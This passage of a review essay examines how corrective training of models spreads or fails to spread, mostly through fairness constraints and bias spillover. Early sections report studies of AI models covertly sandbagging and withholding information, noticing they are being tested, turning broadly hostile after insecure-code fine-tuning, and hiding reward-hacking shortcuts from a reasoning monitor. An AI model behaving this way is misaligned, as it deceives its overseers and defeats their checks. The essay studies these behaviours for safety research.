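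Padalkar and colleagues found a milder version of this problem within a single concept. When retraining pushed detectors away from clear sky, other detectors could learn to respond to clouds, which the original description of "sky" did not include. So they extracted the rules every five rounds of training and updated the description. This helps with new forms of a listed concept, but not with cues that nobody listed.

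### Written rules for language models

Developers can train language models to reason from the text of a rule and then test them in situations that were not part of the training. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini written principles against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information or deliberately doing badly on a test, and trained them to consult these principles before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training situations.

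The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The test cases were unfamiliar in the sense used above, so these results are much stronger evidence than low rates on the training situations would be.

The low rates of covert action may, however, partly reflect behaviour that would not carry over to ordinary use. Schoen and colleagues found that after training, the models recognised more often that they were in a test, and that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. Models could recognise almost any constructed test as a test, however much its scenario differs from those in training. Near misses, which resemble the cases the rule covers but fall outside it, would also be informative. A model that had learned "always disclose everything" would do well on tests of covert action, but it would also reveal a confidential medical record when it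 should not.

### Narrow training that spreads too far

The failures so far mostly involve corrections that do not reach far enough. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of training can also reach too far. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the model supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a broader set. The original model never did so on the selected questions.

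A comparison model was trained on equally flawed code, but the user explained that it was needed for a security class, and that model showed no such change. So the flawed code alone cannot explain the spread. The model that did change seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code in the context it was given. Another version learned to write flawed code only when a trigger phrase appeared. Its hostile answers to other questions also appeared mainly with the trigger, so tests without the phrase would have missed most of them.

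Later work has made this explanation more precise. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Miles Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's activations before and after such training and found a pattern associated with morally dubious characters in text. Increasing this pattern made the harmful answers more common, and reducing it made them less common. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and also began to behave badly elsewhere. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not develop.

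Training may also find the broad change more easily. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) had to add a penalty for changing behaviour in other areas to get a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. Without the penalty, training settled on the general change, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights. This supports Fu and Li's objection to measuring a repair by its weights, because the smaller weight change affected more of the model's behaviour.

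These experiments trained models towards bad behaviour, while a user's correction normally aims at good behaviour, but the mechanism probably doesn't depend on that difference. For example, a rule that makes a model refuse one kind of request could teach it to be generally unhelpful. Near misses would catch only part of this, because the harmful answers in Betley and colleagues' experiment were about subjects far from code. A test for overspreading also has to include unrelated questions.

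### A penalty that changed what a model mentioned

A correction can also change only the outputs it covers and fail to achieve its purpose. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

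*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% is a fall in how often the reasoning used words related to shortcuts. Over the same period, features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves increased by the same proportion, those the model didn't mention became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1), and those it mentioned fell by only about 10%.

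Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This retraining control makes the penalty the likely cause of the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

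Anyone who checked only the model's reasoning would have thought the correction had worked. Testing it on new tasks would not have changed that impression, because the model could have taken shortcuts there without mentioning them too. The failure showed up in shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention, which the penalty was meant to prevent but did not cover as worded. Google could find these because it measured shortcuts in the solutions themselves, separately from the text the penalty acted on.

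## What a fairness rule between two groups demands and changes

The zebra rule covers one picture at a time. A fairness rule usually compares two people, so it can become true through a change to either person's prediction. In 2021, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, used such rules to retrain networks that predict credit risk, income and reoffending. They sorted women and men into five matched bins. The rule for each bin is that any woman and any man in it get the same prediction:

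∀x ∈ Fᵢ, y ∈ Mᵢ: D(x) ↔ D(y)

D is the network's score for "will default on credit", and Fᵢ and Mᵢ are the women and men in bin i. The double arrow means that each side implies the other. Two more rules bring in the training labels by stating that D is true of everyone who defaulted and false of everyone who did not.

### Demographic parity and disparate impact

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez judge the results by two standard measures of fairness between groups. A model has demographic parity if it gives the positive outcome to the same share of each group. The usual score is the gap between the two shares, which should be 0. Disparate impact is one share divided by the other. The ideal is 1, and by a common rule of thumb, 0.8 or higher is acceptable. If a bank approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 0.75.

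The gap and the ratio can disagree when an outcome is rare. If a model predicts default for 2% of women and 1% of men, the gap is only one percentage point but the ratio is 0.5. The ratio also depends on which outcome counts as positive. The same model approves 98% of women and 99% of men, which gives a ratio of 0.99. *FNNC* (Padala and Gujar, 2018) proves that two models with nearly identical scores can have very different ratios.

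### Equal rates without equal predictions

The bin rule and the two measures test different things. Suppose a bin holds 10 women and 10 men, and the model approves 5 of each. The approval rates are equal, so the gap is 0 and the ratio is 1. But if each woman is paired with each man, the model approves both people in 25 of the 100 pairs and refuses both in another 25, so its decisions agree in only 50 pairs.

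If the model then refuses all 10 women and still approves 5 men, 50 pairs still agree, although the gap has grown to 50 points. In general, if the model approves a share w of the women and m of the men, the share of pairs that agree is

wm + (1 − w)(1 − m)

When the men's approval rate m is one half, the share of woman-man pairs who get the same decision is also one half, whatever the women's approval rate. This share can even rise as the two rates move apart. If 9 of 10 women and 9 of 10 men are approved, 82 of the 100 possible pairs get the same decision. Approving the tenth woman but not the tenth man raises that to 90.

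The rule is fully satisfied only if everyone in the bin gets the same answer, because two women whose answers both match the same man's also match each other. Each bin holds a fifth of the women and a fifth of the men, so full satisfaction guarantees demographic parity. But it is a much stronger requirement than parity, and partial satisfaction guarantees nothing about the rates.

A model that approves everyone, or refuses everyone, fully satisfies all five bin rules, so only its errors on the training labels count against it. The formulas for degrees of truth also favour scores near 0 or 1. The rule is fully true of a woman and a man who both score 0, but only 0.56 true if they both score 0.5 (treating the double arrow as two implications joined by "and"), even though their predictions are identical in both cases.

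### A simulated lender

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez first tried the rules on simulated loan customers. Each customer has four hidden qualities, such as income stability and spending restraint, and the product of these qualities determines whether the customer is a good risk. The network receives only indirect signs of them, such as job history and late payments. The simulation distorts those signs for women but keeps the labels independent of sex, so any disparity in the predictions comes from errors in the data.

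They trained a network on the labels, then added the five bin rules and trained it further. Their "disparity impact" fell from 0.64 to less than 0.001. This figure is probably a difference between the sexes, calculated with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output into contributions from each input. It cannot be the ratio they define, because a ratio near 0 would mean that one sex almost never got the positive outcome.

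If the result is read as a difference, it shows that retraining removed almost all of the average disparity. It does not show whether the network could still tell good risks from bad ones, since a network that gave everyone the same score would also have a difference of 0. The paper reports no accuracy for this experiment. The bins also relied on the customers' true quality, which a real lender does not know.

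### Bins based on the model's own scores

For real data, they needed another way to decide who is similar to whom. They ranked the women and the men separately by their scores from the network trained without fairness rules, and split each ranking into fifths. The rule treats the riskiest fifth of women as similar to the riskiest fifth of men, even if their scores are far apart.

This assumes, first, that the unconstrained network ranks people correctly within each sex. If it wrongly marks down women who have taken career breaks, they end up in a bin with riskier men, and the rule then requires the network to treat them like those men. The second assumption is that the outcome is truly as common among women as among men, so that equal ranks mean equal risk. That was true by design in the simulation, but it is not true of the labels in all the real datasets.

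*Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks* (Greco, Alberici and colleagues, 2023) reports figures for Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. The shares of men and women who do differ by 0.200, and their ratio is 0.362. Dividing the gap by 1 minus the ratio gives the higher share, so about 31% of the men and 11% of the women are high earners. If a network predicts everyone correctly, the top fifth of men are all high earners, but only about 55% of the top fifth of women are.

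To satisfy the bin rules fully with the fewest mistakes, the network has to predict a high income for the top fifth of each sex and nobody else. It is now wrong about 11% of the men and 9% of the women. A user may have good reasons to want equal rates anyway, particularly if the labels record past discrimination. But the rule assumes that people with equal ranks are similar, and does not find pairs of similar people whom the network treats differently.

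### Results on Adult, German and COMPAS

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used the Adult, German credit and COMPAS datasets. COMPAS contains criminal records for predicting reoffending. The protected attribute is race in COMPAS and gender in the other two. Their network had two hidden layers of 100 and 50 units. The main baseline was Padala and Gujar's FNNC, which adds a penalty for the fairness measure itself to the network's loss. Its layers had up to 500 units.

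Before the fairness rules were imposed, the networks had a ratio of at most 0.4 and a gap of at least 0.03 on every dataset. Afterwards, they all passed the thresholds for both measures, and their accuracy was 7.1% higher than FNNC's on average. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also compare the networks' accuracy with that of a naive Bayes method, but that method uses a different definition of fairness.

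So the rules worked with a fairly small network and, in this comparison, without the loss of accuracy that might be expected. But beating another method does not show what the rules changed. That would require a comparison with the same network before the rules were added, and the paper's text does not give that network's accuracy or either group's rate before or after.

The 0.8 threshold is also easy to pass on two of the datasets. Greco and colleagues point out that the labels already have a ratio of 0.805 in COMPAS and 0.907 in German. The starting ratios of at most 0.4 are therefore puzzling. Counting bad credit instead of good credit as the positive outcome does not explain them, since the German labels would still have a ratio of about 0.8. The unconstrained networks may have greatly exaggerated the differences in the data, or the ratios may have been measured differently.

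Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also treat a satisfaction below 0.5 on the bin rules as a sign of an unfair model, but a model with equal approval rates can score below that. With their setting of p = 5, which gives extra weight to the worst pairs, a bin in which the model approves half of each sex would score about 0.13. (The averaging formula printed in the paper would give 0.87, but it does not fit their remark that larger values of p approach the minimum.)

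### Closing a gap by making people worse off

A gap can close because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses. The second case is called levelling down, and Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell have criticised fairness methods in machine learning for encouraging it. The table shows one bin, where a model first approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and several possible results of retraining.

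| Result | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | Ratio | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.67 | 48% |
| Women gain | 60% | 60% | 0 | 1 | 52% |
| Both change | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Men lose | 40% | 40% | 0 | 1 | 52% |
| Everyone refused | 0% | 0% | 0 | Undefined | 100% |

The gap is the same in the last four rows, and the bin rule scores highest when nobody gets a loan. Only the approval rates show who gained and who lost, so a user needs both the gap and each group's approval rates before and after retraining.

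The bin rule does not favour improvement over levelling down. If a woman has a default score of 0.8 and a man in her bin has 0.3, the slope of the rule's truth value is about −0.53 with respect to her score and 0.66 with respect to his. Training therefore pushes her score down and his up with similar strength. Which score changes more depends on the labels and on the weights that the two predictions share.

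Greco and colleagues used Logic Tensor Networks with a different rule, which states that everyone in the privileged group gets the positive outcome if and only if everyone in the other group does. In classical logic, almost any model satisfies this rule, because it holds whenever each group includes someone who does not get the outcome. It becomes a rule about rates only because Greco and colleagues replace "everyone" with an ordinary mean.

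They also use the Gödel implication, whose slope with respect to the condition is zero. If each mean covers only its own group, the truth value of the rule is the lower of the two groups' average scores whenever they differ. Training on the rule then raises the lower average and leaves the higher one alone, so the rule itself does not push the model towards levelling down.

They report gaps and ratios, which give the approximate rates below. The accuracy figures are for their network trained without and with the rule.

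| Dataset | Rates before | Rates after | Accuracy without rule | Accuracy with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 31% and 11% | 24% and 22% | 80.5% | 82.3% |
| COMPAS | 49% and 39% | 47% and 45% | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| German | 72% and 65% | 62% and 60% | 67.5% | 69.9% |

On Adult, the lower rate doubled while the higher one fell by about 7 points. On German, both rates after training were below the lower of the two rates before training. If the positive outcome on German is good credit, which seems likely given such high rates, both groups received fewer favourable predictions even though the ratio improved from 0.907 to 0.966.

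The fairness rule may not have caused that fall. The gaps and ratios that Greco and colleagues report for their network without the rule are identical to those of the dataset labels, so the "before" rates probably describe the data rather than the network's predictions. The accuracy figures for the German dataset are not very reassuring either, because a model that predicted good credit for everyone would be right for between 65% and 72% of applicants and would have equal rates for the two groups.

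Apart from accuracy, they tested only the gap and the ratio, which are the measures the rule is designed to improve.

### Pairing each person with a counterpart

Later work avoids the bins by comparing each person with an alternative version of themselves. A model is counterfactually fair if its prediction for someone would have been the same had their sex or race been different, after adjusting everything that sex or race influences. For example, it would make the same prediction for a female law school applicant as for the man she would have been, with the test scores he would have had.

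In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2025) generated these counterparts with a causal model and added the rule that each person and their counterpart must get the same prediction. A model can satisfy this rule fully while approving half of each group, because it does not have to treat everyone in a bin alike. A model that gives everyone the same answer still satisfies the rule.

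The main measure is the average squared difference between the predictions for people and for their counterparts, where 0 is best. These are the results on Adult:

| Training | Difference from counterpart | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.160 | 78.2% |
| Labels and the fairness rule | 0.065 | 75.8% |
| Labels and a separate rule for each combination of gender and race | 0.055 | 81.2% |
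| Counterparts added as training examples, without a rule | 0.074 | 82.5% |

The last row is a useful comparison because it uses the same counterparts. Most of the improvement evidently came from having those counterparts. The single rule improved fairness slightly more than the extra examples did, but its accuracy was almost 7 points lower. The separate rules balanced fairness and accuracy better.

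The measure depends on the causal model being right, since the same method generated the counterparts for training and for testing. When Heilmann and colleagues used counterparts from another generator for both, the rule lowered the difference only from 0.231 to 0.200. They also broke the measure down by subgroup, and one subgroup got worse under the single rule. But they did not report approval rates or parity gaps, so their results do not show whether any group was levelled down.

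### Testing measures that the rule does not mention

Kestel and Kern (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, measured effects outside the rule. Their network predicts whether people on low incomes have public health insurance. They fine-tuned it so that its prediction would stay the same if only the entry for race changed, then measured the gaps in two other kinds of fairness, demographic parity and equalized odds. Equalized odds compares the groups' error rates.

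| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79.1% | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| Rule as a Logic Tensor Networks formula | 79.2% | 0.088 | 0.045 |
| The same aim as an ordinary penalty | 79.4% | 0.091 | 0.047 |

Both versions reduced gaps that they did not directly target, with no loss of accuracy. This is better evidence of a wider change than a satisfaction score would be. A substantial parity gap remained, probably because other entries in the data still carry information related to race. The comparison did not include a copy of the network given the same extra training without either penalty, so the table does not show exactly how much of the improvement came from the penalties.

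Kestel and Kern found that the two fine-tuned models reached almost the same gaps in different ways. The ordinary penalty mainly moved the disadvantaged group's scores towards those of the advantaged group. The logical formula moved the most common scores of both groups towards each other. This difference could matter a great deal to people in the advantaged group, but it isn't visible from the gaps alone.

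### Modelling the source of the bias

All these rules specify what fair predictions should look like. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) instead describes how the training labels became unfair. In one example, a lender wrongly refuses 10% of the people from poor neighbourhoods who could repay a loan. The network estimates whether someone can repay, and a small logic program converts this estimate into the decision the biased lender would probably have made. If the network gives someone from a poor neighbourhood a 0.8 chance of being able to repay, the program predicts a 0.72 chance of a loan.

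Training compares this converted prediction with the biased records, so the network can fit the records without learning their bias. After training, the user can remove the program and use the network's own estimates. The method does not require equal rates. In simulations where the groups really differed, its estimates came close to the true difference, while methods that enforce parity wrongly removed it.

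The most informative test used data on 856 students. The fair labels recorded whether each student had passed an exam, and the biased labels were guesses by people whom researchers had primed to underestimate male students. Adriaensen and colleagues trained models on the guesses and tested them on the exam results. Their method predicted the results better than the other bias-correction methods, and the gap between the sexes in its predictions was close to the real one. Results were similar when they measured equalized odds.

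This goes well beyond checking a constrained measure, because the test labels come from outside the process that the method corrects. The method also requires the rate of each kind of bias, which users often don't know. For the students, these rates were available because the data included both sets of labels. In a simulation with a true bias rate of 30%, small errors in the assumed rate did little harm, but larger ones made the predictions less accurate and moved the gap away from its true value.

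When Adriaensen and colleagues scored the models on the biased guesses instead of the exam results, the other methods appeared to do better. A user who tests a fairness correction on the same kind of labels that made the model unfair could therefore choose the wrong model, even if the test set contains new people.

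## Effects on groups the rule does not name

A fairness rule can bring women's and men's approval rates together and still leave older applicants, or black women, worse off than before. These are related groups, meaning groups that the rule does not name but that share members, attributes or features with the groups it does. If correcting a model's behaviour towards one group changes its behaviour towards another, that change is spillover, and it can help as well as harm. Related groups come in three kinds:

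- Intersections of named groups. If one rule compares women with men and another compares black with white applicants, neither rule names black women.
- Groups under another attribute. Everyone has an age as well as a sex, so a rule about sex also changes predictions for younger and older people.
- Groups that resemble the named one in the features the model uses. A lender's model may mark women down partly for career breaks, and changing how it treats career breaks also affects men who stopped work because of illness. Okapis are related to quaggas in this way, since both have brown coats with stripes on part of the body.

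### Equal by sex and by race, unequal in combination

Suppose a lender receives applications from 100 black men, 100 black women, 100 white men and 100 white women. It approves every black man and every white woman, and refuses everyone else.

| | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose two races and both sexes form four groups of equal size, and a model approves all men of one race, all women of the other and nobody else. Approval rates are then equal by sex and by race, so the gap is 0 and the ratio is 1 for both. This example comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), which names the problem after drawing electoral districts to favour one party. More generally, with an overall approval rate of 50%, rates by sex and by race remain equal if the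 four groups' percentage rates are 50 + d, 50 − d, 50 − d and 50 + d, for any d up to 50. Retraining could therefore raise d from 0 to 50 without changing either measure.

Kearns and colleagues score unfairness to a group as its share of the population times the difference between its rate and the overall rate. The score for Black women in the table is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. The weighting keeps tiny groups, whose rates vary widely by chance, from dominating the result. But if the lender refuses every member of a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the score for that group is only 0.005.

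*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) then tested whether the problem arises on real data. It trained simple classifiers on four datasets to have equal false positive rates for each protected attribute separately. On three of the datasets, this left much more unfairness between subgroups than training that protected the subgroups directly. On the fourth, a dataset of law students, fairness on single attributes was almost enough to give subgroup fairness as well. That dataset has only four protected attributes, but a short list does not guarantee this result, since the Adult dataset has three and still showed a large difference.

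Protecting subgroups directly reduced unfairness but moderately increased the error rate. On data about crime in US communities, the worst unfairness score fell from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. These figures come from the training data, and the search for the worst subgroup can miss some subgroups, so the true unfairness may be higher.

### Fairness on the attribute left out

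Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, applied 11 fairness methods to one attribute at a time and measured fairness on another. They used five datasets with two protected attributes each, four types of model and three measures of fairness. This gave 120 scenarios per method, each averaged over 20 runs.

Fairness on the unconsidered attribute fell in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. The average is not far above chance, because any fall counts, however small, and a method with no real effect on that attribute would produce a fall about half the time.

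The share of scenarios with a statistically significant and large fall in fairness is a better guide, and it averaged 29.1%. A fall counts as large if runs with the method are less fair than runs without it in at least about 71% of comparisons. This threshold measures how consistent the fall is, so a small but steady fall can count as large.

| Method | What it does | Fairness on the other attribute fell | Fell with a large effect |
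|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds synthetic examples to balance the data | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject option classification | Changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta fair classifier | Builds fairness into the training objective | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Reweighting | Gives some training examples more weight | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Equalized odds processing | Adjusts predictions to even out error rates | 22.5% | 3.3% |

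Five of the 11 methods account for about 90% of the large falls, so the choice of method matters a great deal. Reweighting appears to do almost no harm to the other attribute.

Chen and colleagues explain Fair-SMOTE's result by its rebalancing of the data, which can make the data less balanced in other respects. For example, suppose a lender's records contain these people:

- 60 approved men, half of them young
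- 20 approved women, 18 of them young
- 40 refused men and 40 refused women, half of each group young

The approval rate is 60% for men and 33% for women. Adding 40 synthetic approved women, modelled on the real ones, raises the women's rate to 60%. But 36 of the 40 are young, so the approval rate for young people rises from 55% to 68%, while the rate for older people rises only from 44% to 47%. Closing the gap between men and women has roughly doubled the gap between young and older people, from about 10 points to about 20.

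When reject option classification targets sex, it changes uncertain predictions in favour of women and against men. White women and non-white men tend to have the most uncertain predictions, since each belongs to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. The method therefore helps white women at the expense of non-white men, which widens the racial gap.

The effect on the second attribute also depends on its correlation with the first. If the two always coincided, correcting unfairness on one would correct it on the other. Across ten tasks, Chen and colleagues found that fairness on the second attribute fell less often when the two were more positively correlated (a rank correlation of −0.64). In the Default dataset, where sex and age have a slight negative correlation, it fell in about 80% of scenarios.

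This evidence is weak, because the ten tasks come from only five datasets and none of the correlations between attributes is stronger than about 0.1. Two medical datasets have almost identical correlations, yet fairness fell in about 69% of scenarios on one and 50% on the other.

Including both attributes from the start may reduce performance only slightly. Accuracy fell by 2.4% on average, compared with 2.1% for one attribute, although the F1 score fell by 1.7% rather than 0.8%. Reweighting for both attributes narrowed the largest gap between any two combinations of attributes in 90% of scenarios.

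### Three language models tuned on gender questions

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, looked for spillover in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. In one example, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model is asked which teacher is good. The ambiguous version gives no reason to prefer either, so the right answer is that the question can't be answered. A clear version adds that the man has more experience and the woman has many bad reviews, so the right answer is the man.

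They tuned each model on 3,847 gender questions, about half of them ambiguous, using a method that makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. They then tested it on new gender questions and on nine other attributes, counting transgender identity separately. Total accuracy rose on every attribute in all three models. These are the results for physical appearance:

| Model | All questions | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
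|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 68.7% → 75.1% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama | 62.8% → 65.7% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen | 77.5% → 80.7% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

Half of the questions are ambiguous, so the overall change is roughly the average of the changes in the two halves. For Llama, a fall of 14.3 points in one half and a rise of 20.3 in the other average out to a rise of 3.0. Paraschou and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, but in the usual form of that paradox every part shows the opposite trend to the total, whereas here a large gain outweighs a smaller loss.

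The falls for Mistral and Llama are substantial. Qwen's fall is 19 questions out of 788. It is statistically significant according to the paper, but the same table includes an impossible p-value of 1.611, so the paper's significance results need checking. Llama also became less accurate on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (by 5.6 points) and disability (by 4.0).

A wrong answer to an ambiguous question means that the model picked one of the two people. Llama did this on 42% of the ambiguous appearance questions before tuning and 57% afterwards. Paraschou and colleagues measured only accuracy, which does not show how often Llama picked the person who fits the stereotype. If it picked the two people equally often, it was guessing more without favouring anyone. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses BBQ's separate bias score, which measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0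 means no bias.

### How much of the gain was formatting

The models had to reply with a single letter, and Mistral often failed to do so before tuning. For clear questions about appearance, its valid replies rose from 714 of 788 to all 788 after tuning. If an invalid reply counts as wrong, learning the format raises accuracy without making the model fairer.

The paper defines accuracy as correct answers divided by all questions, which would have this effect. However, its percentages fit division by valid replies only. For example, Mistral's 88.77% on ambiguous appearance questions matches 672 correct answers out of 757 valid replies, but no whole number of correct answers out of all 788 questions gives that figure.

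On that reading, formatting explains little of Mistral's gain on clear appearance questions. The model got 338 of 714 right before tuning and 571 of 788 afterwards. Even if all 74 newly valid replies were correct, it still got at least 497 of the original 714 right, or 70%, up from 47%. Formatting therefore accounts for at most 3 of the 25 points gained. The fall on ambiguous questions is also too large for formatting alone to explain. Even if every newly valid reply there was wrong, accuracy on the rest fell from 89% to about 81%.

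Llama and Qwen nearly always gave valid replies from the start, but all three models may have learned the format in a broader sense. The training and test questions come from the same benchmark and have the same structure, so a model could learn to pick a person only when the text contains a clue, which would raise its scores on every attribute. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes it hard to separate learning the content from learning the format. A retraining control tuned on the same number of questions in this format, but about neutral subjects, would help separate the two.

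### When spillover helps

Accuracy on ambiguous questions rose in 19 of the 27 combinations of model and untargeted attribute. Llama gained 11.6 points on race, for example. The paper's average gains, between 2.8 and 3.7 points, overstate the spillover because they include the gender questions, even those used for tuning. For the nine other attributes alone, the average gain is 1.1 points for Mistral and 0.3 for Llama.

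The figure for Qwen is about 1.9 points, after correcting an apparent copying error. The paper gives Qwen's initial accuracy on ambiguous transgender questions as 83.3%, the same as its accuracy on all transgender questions. The total adds up only if the true accuracy on the ambiguous questions was about 96.3%.

*Open-DeBias* (2025) provides more evidence of helpful spillover. It describes small sets of added weights trained on 500 BBQ questions for each of five attributes, including age, gender and religion. A model with these weights did better than one corrected by an earlier method on all categories, including those left out of training. Results varied little with the choice of training categories. This could be because the model learned something general about answering such questions, but a gain over another corrected model does not directly measure spillover.

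### Four techniques on ten models

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four ways of reducing bias on ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters:

- Logit steering finds a direction in the activations that separates pairs such as "He is" and "She is", and removes it from one layer.
- Activation patching removes the same direction from the last five layers.
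- BiasEdit trains small networks to calculate changes to the model's weights.
- Prompt debiasing tells the model to avoid stereotypes.

Each run targeted bias about gender, race, religion or profession, and Chand and colleagues then measured all four. They used StereoSet, which gives a context such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and compares how likely the model finds a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated sentence as the next one. The main score combines coherence (how often the model prefers a related sentence to the unrelated one) with the percentage of cases in which it prefers the stereotype:

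score = coherence × min(stereotype, 100 − stereotype) / 50

The score improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6% of runs and worsened significantly on the other three biases in 31.5% of evaluations. Because the first figure covers only improvements on the target and the second only harm elsewhere, they don't show that the harm outweighed the benefit.

A score can also fall without any increase in bias. A model with a coherence of 90 that prefers the stereotype 60% of the time scores 72. If its coherence falls to 85 and its preference for stereotypes stays the same, it scores 68. Lost coherence probably explains some of the harm in the experiment. When a technique targeted profession bias, the score for profession itself fell by 3.2 points on average, so the damage extended to the targeted group. Every technique except BiasEdit reduced the targeted preference for stereotypes in fewer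 than half of its runs, so the harm often occurred without any reduction in the targeted bias.

Religion had both the largest helpful and the largest harmful spillovers, which Chand and colleagues take as a sign that models closely link religion with other subjects. They also point out that the cause may simply be StereoSet's small number of religion questions, 78 after filtering compared with 976 about race. For the model that scores 72 above, a changed preference on a single religion question moves the score by about 2.3 points, compared with less than 0.2 for a race question.

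BiasEdit produced the three most helpful spillovers. Coherence improved in two of those runs but fell by more than 20% in the third, so that model showed less preference for stereotypes but also became worse at understanding text.

### Newer and larger models

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, found a clear case of harmful spillover in Bielik-11B-v3, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. They asked models to answer as 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education, and to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. They compared the spread of answers with a real survey, then tuned Bielik on the five groups it matched worst, all American, using survey answers on non-religious subjects.

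| Groups | Number | Change in distance from real answers | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, used in tuning | 5 | −16.8% | 5 | 0 |
| Other American | 12 | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Slovak | 23 | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| Chinese | 23 | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |

The 58 groups not used in tuning showed no significant change overall, but as with the BBQ totals, pooling hid opposite effects. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the pattern to a shift towards higher answers for all groups. The average real answer is 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China, so the shift moved Slovak answers closer to the real ones and Chinese answers further away. The 50% change looks large partly because Bielik had matched the Chinese groups well before tuning. Even after tuning, their average distance was 0.25, compared with 0.29 for the American groups before it.

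Qwen3-4B's answers got worse for four of the five Chinese groups it was tuned on and for most other Chinese groups, but improved for most American groups. An overall shift towards higher answers would also fit these results, even though the training examples came from a largely secular population. The study uses one test question and three countries, so it can't show how common such shifts are.

*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) covers larger models but looks at character traits instead of groups. It measures how much a prompt that changes one trait also changes others, and compares this with the pattern in about 26,000 people. When the prompt raised a trait, the average mismatch was 0.69 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.37 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Larger models may have smaller side effects of this kind, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The models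 tuned in the studies of groups had at most 11 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 could behave differently.

### Shared features or shifted caution

One explanation for spillover is that a model uses some of the same internal features to represent several groups, so changing its treatment of one changes its treatment of the others. Chand and colleagues favour this view and argue that Western texts about religion often involve gender roles, ethnicity and particular occupations. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) supports part of it, finding that language models spread information about race and ethnicity over many internal units and can reuse the same components in different tasks. But neither study shows that spillover is greatest where groups share the most features. Chand and colleagues calculated a direction for each bias, so they could test this by checking whether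 biases with similar directions affect each other more.

Alternatively, tuning may change how readily the model commits to an answer, whichever group the question is about. A less cautious model would do worse on ambiguous questions, where it should decline to choose, and better on clear ones. All three of Paraschou and colleagues' models showed this pattern on questions about physical appearance. However, Llama improved on both kinds of question about race and age, and a uniform loss of caution would have made it worse on the ambiguous ones. A change in caution can't explain the StereoSet results either, because that test has no option to decline.

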